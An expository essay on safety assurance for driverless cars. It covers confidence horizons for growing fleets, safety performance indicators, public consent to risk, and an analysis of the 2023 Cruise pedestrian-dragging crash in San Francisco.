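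Some faults give no such warning. In the roundtable discussion *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Koopman described a widely used computer vision system that his team had tested on slightly noisy video. It failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests, often for long stretches when a human viewer could see them plainly. A car that relied on this system could pass a hundred road workers without recording anything unusual, as long as none of them stepped into its path. Koopman concluded that the hard part is noticing such problems, and that engineers can fix them once they do.

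A heavy tail also weakens the argument because the near misses may all have different causes. In the earlier example with 100,000 kinds of rare event, if engineers permanently fix each kind the first time a car meets it, they will have fixed about 10% of the kinds after a billion miles. The other 90% will be as dangerous as before. The feedback works, but far too slowly to support a claim that the company has already made.

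*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls for both an operational measure and an engineering correction each time a car meets an unusual situation. The operational measure matters more in a heavy tail because it can cover many kinds of event at once. If the cars slow down for anything they can't classify, the company gains some protection against events it has never seen. This measure wouldn't help with the vision system that failed to detect people in yellow vests, because the car had nothing to classify.

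### Whether the company will act

In the million-trip calculation, a false assumption counts as caught only if the company also acts on the alarm. If the monitor detects 99% of false assumptions but the company acts on only nine alarms in ten, about 11% of false assumptions go uncorrected and the bound rises from 0.2 to 1.2. A monitor that detected only 89% would give about the same bound if the company acted on every alarm.

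There are good reasons to doubt that every company would act. Koopman argues in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that companies inevitably put survival above their internal safety goals, and that the penalty for cutting corners may come only after the next funding round. At the 2021 roundtable, he said that a design change can cost more than settling the expected lawsuits. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, warned there of the moral hazard that financial pressure may cloud decisions about deployment. He complained that Aurora's filing for its stock market listing did not disclose its standard for removing safety drivers. Investors couldn't tell whether the company would wait until it was highly confident that its trucks were safer than human drivers, or remove the safety drivers in the hope that the trucks would become safer.

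Koopman and Wagner's remedy is a robust and transparent safety culture. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (Wagner and Gittleman, 2026) develops this idea by combining safety performance indicators with a "just culture", in which managers distinguish honest error from risky and reckless conduct. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company investigates instead of looking for someone to blame. That should make employees more willing to report problems. It helps less when employees have already reported a problem and executives decide to keep the cars running.

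Outsiders can limit that discretion. In a presentation to San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman (2023) asked for reports of injuries, crashes, traffic violations and disrupted emergency services, in a form that officials could audit. He wanted the reporting to continue after the test phase, when Positive Trust Balance relies on it most. Legal duties to report incidents serve the same purpose. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that companies will cut corners without sufficient regulation and clear standards.

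A company can also limit its own discretion to some extent. The driverless truck developer Kodiak says that in its risk assessment, a lack of sufficient evidence counts against the company, though Kodiak still decides what counts as sufficient. Under such a rule, an unexamined kind of situation delays the release instead of being left out of the argument, as it would be under a looser rule.

### Field feedback in safety standards

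Standards could also make feedback less voluntary. Johansson and Koopman (2022), in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, proposed building it into future safety standards, including ISO 26262. Their model is DevOps, the software industry's practice of releasing changes often and using data from operation to plan the next ones. They still require the initial deployment to be safe.

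Johansson and Koopman also wanted to learn whether the engineering practices in safety standards make products safer. A standard such as ISO 26262 prescribes practices in the belief that they do, but the link between practice and outcome is often weak. They proposed tracing that link explicitly, from the safety case to the engineering practices and then to what happens on the road. Standards committees might then find that they can drop some practices and have to add others.

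For example, a standard might require two independent reviews of all braking software. If braking faults in service are just as common in software that passed both reviews as in software that passed only one, the second review may be a waste of effort. This would be difficult to establish, because companies with different review processes also differ in their sensors, cities and fleet sizes, and serious crashes are too rare to separate the effects of these differences. Committees would have to compare more common kinds of fault across several companies, which would first have to share their data.

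Parts of the idea have entered the standards. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, adds a clause on the period after customers start using a function (ISO, 2022). *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), a literature review, reports efforts to bring elements of DevOps into ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving.

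Frequent updates also undermine the feedback they depend on. Erdogan, Strandberg and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Johansson, consider rapid deployment of new versions essential for automated driving, but each new version may introduce a new false assumption. If a company updates its software every 5,000 trips, a monitor that needs 10,000 trips to detect a problem will never collect enough data on any one version, unless the company can show that data from earlier versions still apply.

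### Exposing the public to the remaining doubt

A driverless release puts everyone on the road at risk, including people who gain nothing from it. The argument for accepting that risk is that human drivers are dangerous too. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and if self-driving cars are safer, every year of delay means more deaths. Koopman and Wagner call reducing this loss of life a prime motive for releasing the cars quickly, but they also warn that a premature release could cause more harm than human drivers do.

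Widen objects to the reasoning itself, which he calls "losses now, gains later". He thinks it looks a lot like using people on the highways as guinea pigs. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) likewise compares road testing to a research experiment. Passengers can give informed consent before they get in, but nobody can ask every pedestrian the car might meet. Medicine has a similar problem with research on emergency patients who can't respond. American rules allow such research but don't assume that everyone consents. *Mutual Benefit* suggests seeking consent from the community instead, and argues that a community can consent only if companies share their data.

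Many people affected feel that nobody asked for their consent. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes San Francisco residents who describe themselves as lab rats, and one who objects to being "an unwilling participant in their beta testing".

The objection is too broad if it forbids every risk without individual consent, because pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with 18-year-old drivers either. Koopman's 2026 essay distinguishes the two cases on the grounds that young drivers are a small share of all drivers and most of them mature, whereas a whole city of robotaxis could drive like 18-year-olds for a long time. A false assumption behind a driverless release also affects every car with the same software, while human errors aren't shared in this way.

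Who bears the risk matters as well as its size. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that decisions about exposing road users to risk should consider how vulnerable they are and whether they accepted the risk voluntarily. In a thought experiment, Koopman imagines robotaxis whose passengers never die but which triple the risk to pedestrians. Total deaths would fall considerably, but people who can't afford a robotaxi would be in more danger than today. He therefore wants a separate limit on the risk shifted to any identifiable group, which would apply however much total deaths fell. Koopman and Wagner's proposal is compatible with such a limit, since they say that a risk target should consider how harm is distributed. A pilot would then need separate indicators for pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, and these would take longer to raise an alarm because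 the groups are smaller.

Koopman has also proposed a safety margin. He told the roundtable that he had put the required level at 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, partly because the real world would be harder than the tests. With a tenfold margin, a car can be ten times worse than its developer expected and still match a human. The margin protects the public against moderate errors in the estimate but does little if an assumption is completely wrong, because claiming a higher level of safety hardly reduces the doubt in Bishop and colleagues' formula.

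Public trust, which gives the proposal its name, is a poor substitute for such protections. For *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues surveyed 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area who had encountered self-driving cars as passengers or on the street. They found that 61% trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 13% nationally. Familiarity may well explain part of the gap, although 376 of the respondents had ridden in a robotaxi and may have trusted the cars beforehand. But an uneventful ride is almost no evidence about a danger that occurs once in a million trips, and Koopman worries that people come to trust the cars too quickly.

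A more cautious approach is to start with conservative assumptions and relax them as data arrive. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2022) derive a car's driving policy from statistical confidence limits instead of best estimates. In the earlier camera example, the car would drive slowly enough to be safe at the conservative miss rate until the fleet had encountered enough pedestrians to establish the lower rate. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* combines precautionary driving with checks during operation of the models and assumptions it relies on.

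This moves much of the burden of uncertainty from pedestrians to the company and its passengers, who put up with slower trips until the evidence improves. It also gives the company a commercial reason to collect good data. The limits protect people only against dangers that engineers have thought to measure, so even with a cautious fleet, someone still has to look for dangers the engineers have missed.

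## From pilot to growing fleet: how far safe operation supports more operation

Once a company's first driverless cars have run for some months without a mishap, it has to decide how many more to put on the road. The clean record is a reason to expand, but it is weak evidence by itself. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that it would take 275 million miles of driving without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars are at least as safe as the average American driver.

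American drivers cause about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, slightly more than the one per 100 million behind the earlier figure of 300 million miles. If self-driving cars had the same rate r and fatalities were independent, their chance of driving n miles without one would be about e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

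A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would need about 60 years to cover this distance. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, since it has only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a fatality.

Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) studied how to combine such evidence with the results of operational testing. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report that an assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles if they are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers.

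The figure comes from comparing two possibilities. Cars that are 100 times safer than human drivers have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, while cars that only just miss the target have a 47% chance. The clean record is about twice as likely if the cars are very safe, which is enough to raise 90% confidence to 95%. The calculation assigns all of the remaining 10% probability to cars that only just miss the target. This is the most pessimistic choice because much worse cars would probably have had a fatal crash by then.

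### A smaller question

Sixty-nine million miles is still far more than most pilot programs can drive, so Bishop and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a fleet will have no mishap over a limited amount of future operation, such as the next year. A regulator could use this estimate to approve one year of service, and an insurer could use it to set a premium.

The approach has roots in aviation. The aircraft of one type may together make between 100 million and a billion flights, but flight tests before certification provide only about 1,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argued that certifiers initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of flights, when few aircraft are flying, and that safe flights in that period then support the next six months with a larger fleet.

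Bishop and colleagues' calculation starts from the prior confidence P, which is the assessor's probability, before operation begins, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it has such a fault, each trip carries some unknown probability q of a mishap. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require the assessor to state how plausible every possible value of q is. Few experts could justify such judgements, because they have seen few comparable systems and rarely learn how reliable those were. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only what the assessor can justify, in this case P, and assumes the distribution of q that gives the worst prediction.

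Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the worst case puts all of the doubt on a single value of q. The prediction then takes four steps:

1. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have completed its past operation without a mishap.
2. Its chance of completing k times as much operation without a mishap is xᵏ, so its chance of doing both is x^(k+1).
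3. A system without faults always does both. Counting both possibilities, the chance of a clean past is P + (1 − P)x, and the chance of a clean past and a clean future is P + (1 − P)x^(k+1).
4. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a clean future for a system whose past was clean.

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest result:

P(no mishap) ≥ min over x of (P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

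The table shows the calculation for 90% prior confidence and five times as much future operation as past operation.

| Faulty system's chance of a clean past (x) | Its chance of a clean future (x⁵) | Probability of no mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | almost 0 | 0.989 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.949 |
| 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.940 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.963 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The worst case is a system of intermediate danger, at x = 0.69, because a very dangerous system would probably have had a mishap already and a nearly harmless one will probably have none in the next period either. A company with 90% prior confidence and one year without a mishap can therefore be at least 94% confident of having no mishaps over the next five years with the same fleet.

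Being cautious is hard without this calculation. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally plausible if the system is faulty. This assessor's confidence rises much too fast. The assumption looks pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system would fail on half of its trips on average, but a few clean trips nearly rule out such a system. With a prior confidence of 50% and 1,000 clean trips, the assessor would predict a 99.95% chance of another 1,000 clean trips, compared with 83% in the worst case.

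### The confidence horizon of a growing fleet

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which a company can claim the probability it requires. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence a company needs for different horizons if it wants a 95% chance of no mishap:

| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation (k) | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
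| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

The clean record provides much of the support for operation over a short horizon, but if the horizon is 100 times the past operation, the company has to be about 95% confident before it starts.

These multiples refer to amounts of operation, such as vehicle-months. If the fleet stays the same size, they also apply to calendar time, so with k = 5 two clean months support the next ten. A growing fleet gets through the same number of vehicle-months sooner. Suppose a company starts with no cars and adds them at a steady rate. Its total operation after t months is proportional to t². If h is the horizon in months, then

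(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

With k = 5, the factor is 1.45. One clean year supports about the next 17 months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. The production rate makes no difference as long as it is steady, because a company that adds cars faster also gathers experience faster. But if the company doubles its production after five years, the horizon drops at once from 7.2 years to 5.8.

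Bishop and colleagues work through an example with vehicles built for a restricted site, such as a mine or a factory. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which makes 120 vehicle-months. The prior confidence is 92%, so k is 5 and the horizon is 5 × 120 = 600 vehicle-months. The five vehicles alone would take ten years to reach it, but the company adds ten vehicles a month, so the fleet reaches it in ten months. In that time, the original five run for 50 vehicle-months and the new ones for 10 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 550.

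In the alternative plan, the company adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that. The horizon never falls below 15.4 months, but the fleet is smaller, with 41 vehicles instead of 125 after the first year.

Whether five extra months are worth having 84 fewer vehicles depends on how quickly the company can react. The horizon is the time it has to study the results and decide what to do next before the risk exceeds the agreed level. A company that needs a year to investigate a problem and get a change approved can't operate safely with a ten-month horizon. If no mishap occurs, the horizon starts growing again soon after the dip.

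The total risk stays bounded as a company keeps extending its horizon in this way. If the prior confidence of 92% is justified, the chance of ever having a mishap is at most 8%, however long the fleet runs.

### What the prior confidence has to carry

The guarantee therefore depends on whether 92% is justified. Bishop and colleagues consider it plausible that there are no dangerous faults in a very simple safety function, such as software that brakes when a lidar detects that the vehicle is approaching a fixed obstacle too fast. They don't claim this for cars that use machine learning in city traffic. Even carefully verified software can have faults that cause failures surprisingly often. The early Space Shuttle software, for example, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

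For such cars, the assessor can replace "no dangerous fault" with "a mishap rate below a very low limit". In Bishop and colleagues' example, a developer is 80% confident that its cars will have at most one accident per 100 million km and wants a 90% chance of no accident during testing. This gives k = 3. The developer runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, a total of 13 vehicle-months. Its horizon is then three times that total, 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

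This shortcut works only while the limit itself adds almost no risk. Each test car drives 10,000 km a month, so 100 vehicle-months come to a million km, and cars exactly at the limit would have a 1% chance of an accident over that distance. A production fleet of 3,000 cars driving 200 km a day covers a million km in less than two days. In under six months it covers 100 million km, over which cars at the limit would have a 63% chance of an accident. More accident-free driving doesn't solve this, because in the worst case the cars are never better than the limit. The developer has to justify a lower limit with other evidence, such as more extensive simulation or formal verification.

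The calculation also assumes that the vehicles and their surroundings stay the same. A mine operator can avoid changing its vehicles, but a robotaxi company has to show after each software update that its earlier miles still count as evidence. Researchers are still developing methods for this, as in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026).

A single mishap caused by the system ends the argument, because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault, which reduces P to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic. When a supposedly faultless product fails, its maker normally withdraws it and then either fixes the fault or shows that the design was not to blame. This makes sense early on, when a serious crash would be alarming anyway. But cars that meet a target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles still have about a 10% chance of one within the first 10 million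 miles, and a 50% chance within 70 million. After such a crash, the company needs to know whether its cars are acceptable and the crash was bad luck, or whether they were dangerous all along. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet answer this. They recommend it for the early growth of a robotaxi fleet and, probably, for the whole life of vehicles on restricted sites.

### When trips are not independent

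The calculation treats each trip as an independent test, but a sudden change in the weather can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and every car in the fleet may have the same weakness. Bishop and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. Their colleague Kizito Salako has examined what happens if an assessor is not quite sure that trips are independent.

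*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If this is higher than the ordinary failure rate, failures come in clusters. In the extreme case, all trips have the same outcome, so a million clean trips provide no more evidence than one.

A long run of trips without failure can therefore end up lowering confidence in the system. Suppose an assessor believes that the system is probably very reliable but not perfect, and gives some small probability to positive correlation between trip outcomes. Clean trips raise confidence at first. After enough of them, even a very reliable system should have failed at least once, while a system whose trips all turn out alike would still have a clean record. Further clean trips then become evidence of correlation,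 and confidence in the system falls. The trips might all turn out alike because the tests were too easy or because the company's software did not recognise failures when they occurred.

A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the system fails on at most about 1 demand in 21,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the test results are positively correlated, the limit at the same confidence rises to 1 in 10.

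Systems that may have no faults are an exception, because a faultless system could run forever without failing. For these systems, clean trips never lower confidence, but doubt about independence still limits how high it can rise. With 70% prior confidence that the system is faultless and a 5% probability of positive correlation, confidence that the failure rate is low enough can't exceed about 93%, however many clean trips follow.

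Another exception is a system that has already failed once or twice. A mixture of failures and successes rules out the possibility that all trips have the same outcome, so later trips without failure can eventually raise confidence close to certainty, though this takes a great deal of driving.

Salako and Zhao's worst case is extreme for a fleet that drives in many places and at all hours, and a company could collect evidence against it. Milder forms of correlation are harder to dismiss. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter, and fast growth makes this mistake easier. A fleet that grows steadily from zero does half of its driving in the last 29% of its operating period, which is the last seven months of two years. If those months ran from April to October, the fleet's total mileage would greatly overstate its experience with snow. A company can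 reduce the problem by requiring enough clean operation in each season and district before it expands there.

### Koopman's objection

According to the abstract in *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman argued in a December 2022 talk that bootstrapping, or growing a fleet on the basis of its safe miles so far, exposes road users to undue risk. He applied this criticism to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and to companies that release a software update to a few cars first and then gradually to the rest.

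If the system in the example with 92% prior confidence does have a dangerous fault, its chance of a mishap is, in the worst case, 31% during the pilot and 84% in the period that follows. The company learns that its prior confidence was misplaced when someone gets hurt. With k = 5, the total amount of operation can increase sixfold before the company reaches its horizon. Six such steps without a mishap would take it from 120 vehicle-months to 5.6 million.

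Koopman proposed basing growth on the safety case instead. A company might, for example, expand from 100 cars to 300 only after it checked the assumptions that the larger fleet depends on, explained every surprise from the pilot and kept its safety performance indicators within their thresholds. A pilot in which the cars met no emergency vehicles would then not justify expanding into streets around a fire station.

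Bishop and colleagues partly answered this point in their paper, which appeared before the talk. They agree that a company needs good reasons to believe its system is safe before the first trip, and stress that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". But companies already expand step by step, and intuition is a poor guide to how much confidence 1,000 incident-free kilometres justify. With the calculation, a company can at least see when it is expanding too fast. It can't determine whether its next fleet should have 300 cars or 3,000 from the fact alone that all the indicators in its safety case are within their thresholds.

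Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, is more relaxed about early deployment. In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, he recommends that companies use supervised driving and simulation to convince themselves that their cars are safe, then release the cars on trial and withdraw them if they have too many incidents. Cars that are far worse than the safety goal would come off the road very quickly. He accepts that no company will complete the miles needed for full proof, because the software will be replaced long before then. But because incidents are rare, a company following this plan would be slow to notice cars that are only two or three times as dangerous as the goal allows.

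Koopman requires much more evidence for arguments from mileage. In the podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he said that such an argument might become credible after 10, 20 or 50 mishaps, if the company had been changing its software all along. The record would then also reflect how well the company manages changes. He also said that the industry was very far from having enough miles for this, and that even the calculation that gives the earliest answer is unrealistically optimistic.

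His criticism applies most strongly to the prior confidence. For a 95% chance of no mishap, a company with 82% prior confidence may run as much again as it has already run, while a company with 92% may run five times as much. It is hard to imagine an assessor reliably telling 82% from 92%, so a manager who wants to expand could multiply the permitted exposure by five with a small, sincere change of opinion. Bishop and colleagues themselves call for case studies on how to choose such values from the evidence.

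The two approaches can work together, and Bishop and colleagues see their method as part of the kind of continuous assurance that Koopman advocates. Their method needs a prior confidence, and a well-checked safety case is the best available source for it. The company could use the safety case to decide whether to expand and the confidence horizon to limit how far. The horizon is easier to defend as a limit on growth than as a reason for it. To be cautious, the company could calculate the horizon with the lowest prior confidence that a sceptical reviewer would propose.

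### What near misses add

The horizon calculation uses only the fact that the pilot had no mishap. A pilot also produces near misses, late detections and emergency stops. One way to include them is to define "mishap" more broadly. Bishop and colleagues would normally prefer to count potential accidents, such as violations of a safety envelope, but they note that logs may be reliable only for serious accidents.

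A simple extension of their formula, which is not in their paper, shows how much such events could contribute. In the example with 92% prior confidence and k = 5, the worst-case chance of a mishap in the next period is 4.8%. Suppose that any dangerous fault causes 100 near misses for every mishap, and that the pilot had no near misses that engineers could trace to the system. A faulty system would have been much less likely to complete the pilot without one, so the worst-case chance falls to about 0.15%.

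This result depends on every fault giving such warnings. If one dangerous fault in ten gives no warning, like the earlier vision system's failure to detect people in yellow raincoats, the figure rises to about 0.6%, and faults without warnings account for most of it.

In a pilot, some near misses will occur even if the cars are acceptably safe, so engineers need to know how many to expect. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts accidents from more common events. The simulated car drives fast or slowly, at a junction or between junctions, and sometimes meets a hazard that requires braking. It may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often hazards occur, and they showed in earlier work how to estimate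 perception failures from a public dataset.

In their data, a car driving fast between junctions has to brake for something about 171 times an hour. They cite a limit of one accident per 100,000 hours, roughly the rate of an average German driver. Suppose that all driving is like this and that one overlooked hazard in 100 leads to an accident. To stay within the limit, the car can then overlook at most one hazard in about 171,000, or one every 1,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day would overlook one hazard a day but have an accident only once in 100 days. If it overlooked ten a day, engineers would notice within the first few days, probably before an accident.

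As with any leading indicator, the prediction is reliable only if the assumed link to accidents holds. This model also covers only hazards that call for braking. If overlooked hazards turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the company would have to lower its limit and shorten its horizon.

The company also has to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. If it allows a manoeuvre, analysts can usually tell from what happened next whether that was right. If it intervenes, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as they do when a safety driver takes over, and this requires detailed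 logs of the situation before the intervention.

Salako and Muhammad show that counting every monitor error simply as a failure, without identifying which ones were missed dangers, can make the conclusions too optimistic, even though a company might think it cautious. In their example, the monitor has worked without error for long enough to give 95% confidence in its reliability, and then it fails once. An assessor who knows only that it failed can regain 95% confidence after enough further correct decisions, but one who also knows that it missed a danger may never regain it. This is because, as far as the second assessor can tell, a good monitor might almost never miss a danger, and a single miss would then be strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one.

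The second assessor can recover if there is evidence that even good monitors make each kind of error at some minimum rate. This evidence could come from earlier tests of the same monitor or from field studies of similar ones. A company that wants to use near misses to justify a larger fleet should collect this evidence before the pilot starts, because after the first failure it will be tempted to choose whatever minimum rate makes the failure look normal.

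## Cruise in San Francisco: a pilot deployment and the duty to report

In the summer of 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was expanding its driverless taxi service in San Francisco and preparing to open in Los Angeles. On 2 October one of its cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company has since ceased operations.

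Much of what outsiders know comes from an inquiry that Cruise and General Motors (GM) commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that GM was also the law firm's client and that the report contains almost nothing about Cruise's interactions with GM. The lawyers interviewed no regulators and did not review Cruise's safety engineering. The crash reconstruction is more reliable because it is based on the car's own data, although Cruise redacted parts of it.

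### The second movement

The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the inquiry's separate timelines.

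| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the car is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane; the car has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's suggest a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, apart from intermittent detections |
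| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
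| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car could have avoided her entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. But before the impact, the software made one important correct decision, which was to brake hard for an object it could not identify because the object might be a person.

After the impact, the car's software wrongly inferred that the collision had come from the side. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response based on the point of impact, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Exponent found that the software made the wrong choice because it misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was (summarised in Carrier Management, 2024). She was so close that the car's body largely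 hid her from its lidar.

The failed assumption was that pulling over is the safe response after a collision unless the software recognises a reason to stay put. Pulling over is meant to bring the car to a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach one. Despite the name, reaching this condition does not always minimise risk. Pulling over makes it less likely that another vehicle will hit the stopped car, but it greatly increases the danger to anyone underneath.

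This was an aggressive assumption because it relied on the software's perception just after a crash, when perception is hardest. The conservative alternative was to keep the car still after any impact that might involve a person until a human had looked. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could have done this. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, or about three seconds after it first stopped, but by then it was already moving again, having waited only a twentieth of a second. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

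The car could hardly detect its mistake, because the tracking failure that made it pull over also kept it from detecting the person it was dragging. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software never recognised them. The car stopped because it detected wheel slip, which didn't depend on tracking her. Without that signal, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. It still took five seconds from the first wheelspin to come to a final stop. A monitor that used a lower slip threshold after collisions and stopped the car immediately rather than gradually would probably have shortened the dragging, without needing to identify the cause of the slip.

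### One event in 10 to 100 million miles

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to estimate how often the fault might cause harm. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles, and Cruise concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

If such collisions occur independently, the two ends of that range imply these chances over five million miles:

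| Average distance between such collisions | Chance of none | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 61% | 39% |
| 100 million miles | 95% | 5% |

An indicator that counted these collisions would therefore most likely have stayed at zero until the fault injured someone, whatever its threshold. Establishing even the safer end of the range would have taken about 300 million miles without such a collision, 60 times Cruise's total mileage.

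The crash suggests that the true figure lies towards the dangerous end of Cruise's range. A fleet with one such collision per 10 million miles was about eight times as likely to have had one by then as a fleet with one per 100 million. The fault would also have been much more visible in production. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day covers about 373,000 miles a day, so it would average one such collision every 27 days at the higher rate and one every nine months at the lower rate.

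Leading indicators provided far more data, but mostly on how well the cars avoided people, whereas the failed assumption concerned what a car does after hitting someone. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, it had analysed 2,759 reports on how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. If they all date from the five million miles, there was about one conflict every 4,500 miles, often enough for engineers to track from week to week.

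Only five of the conflicts ended in a collision with a pedestrian. A fault that appeared in 20% of such collisions would have had a 41% chance of not appearing in any of the other four. NHTSA also counted three collisions with injuries, but Cruise had described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury. NHTSA's summary gives no dates, so the other two may have happened later, while Cruise was testing with safety drivers, or Cruise's description may have been wrong.

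A more useful indicator would have been how accurately the software identified where the car had been hit. After every collision, including a bump from behind in slow traffic, an engineer could have compared the software's output with the video. If the software was wrong one time in ten, checking 50 collisions would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing at least one error. Checking ordinary bumps might still not have revealed this fault, which Cruise said could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. To test for it, Cruise would have had to anticipate such collisions and stage them with dummies.

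Cruise employees called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) replies in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that a pedestrian being thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable. Koopman accepts that predicting exactly where the person will land may be impractical. The car could still have slowed down when a collision beside it became likely.

### Complaints, a fire engine and pressure to clear the road

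San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. The city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before any expansion and to allow growth only in steps (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision*, 2023). In August 2023 the CPUC nevertheless allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge the general public for rides.

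A week later, a Cruise car drove through a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, injuring a passenger in the robotaxi. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had Cruise cut its active fleet by half. Cruise continued with its expansion plans within that limit.

These events contradicted the broad assumption that the cars could cope with unusual scenes without a person on board, although none of them directly indicated that a car would drag someone. Koopman considers them ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. A driver would probably have prevented the dragging by pressing the stop button, though Uber's crash in Tempe showed that this depends on the driver paying attention.

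The complaints may have made the dragging more likely. Koopman suspects that criticism for blocking traffic led Cruise to program its cars to pull over at once, though the redacted inquiry doesn't confirm this. If so, Cruise responded to a frequent, visible problem by increasing a rare danger for which it had no data. A safety case could have exposed the conflict by claiming both that a car clears the road quickly and that it never moves while someone may be underneath. An engineer who changed the car's behaviour to support one claim would then have had to check the other.

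The inquiry didn't cover Cruise's risk analyses or backlog of unsolved problems, so it remains unknown whether its engineers had already recorded this hazard.

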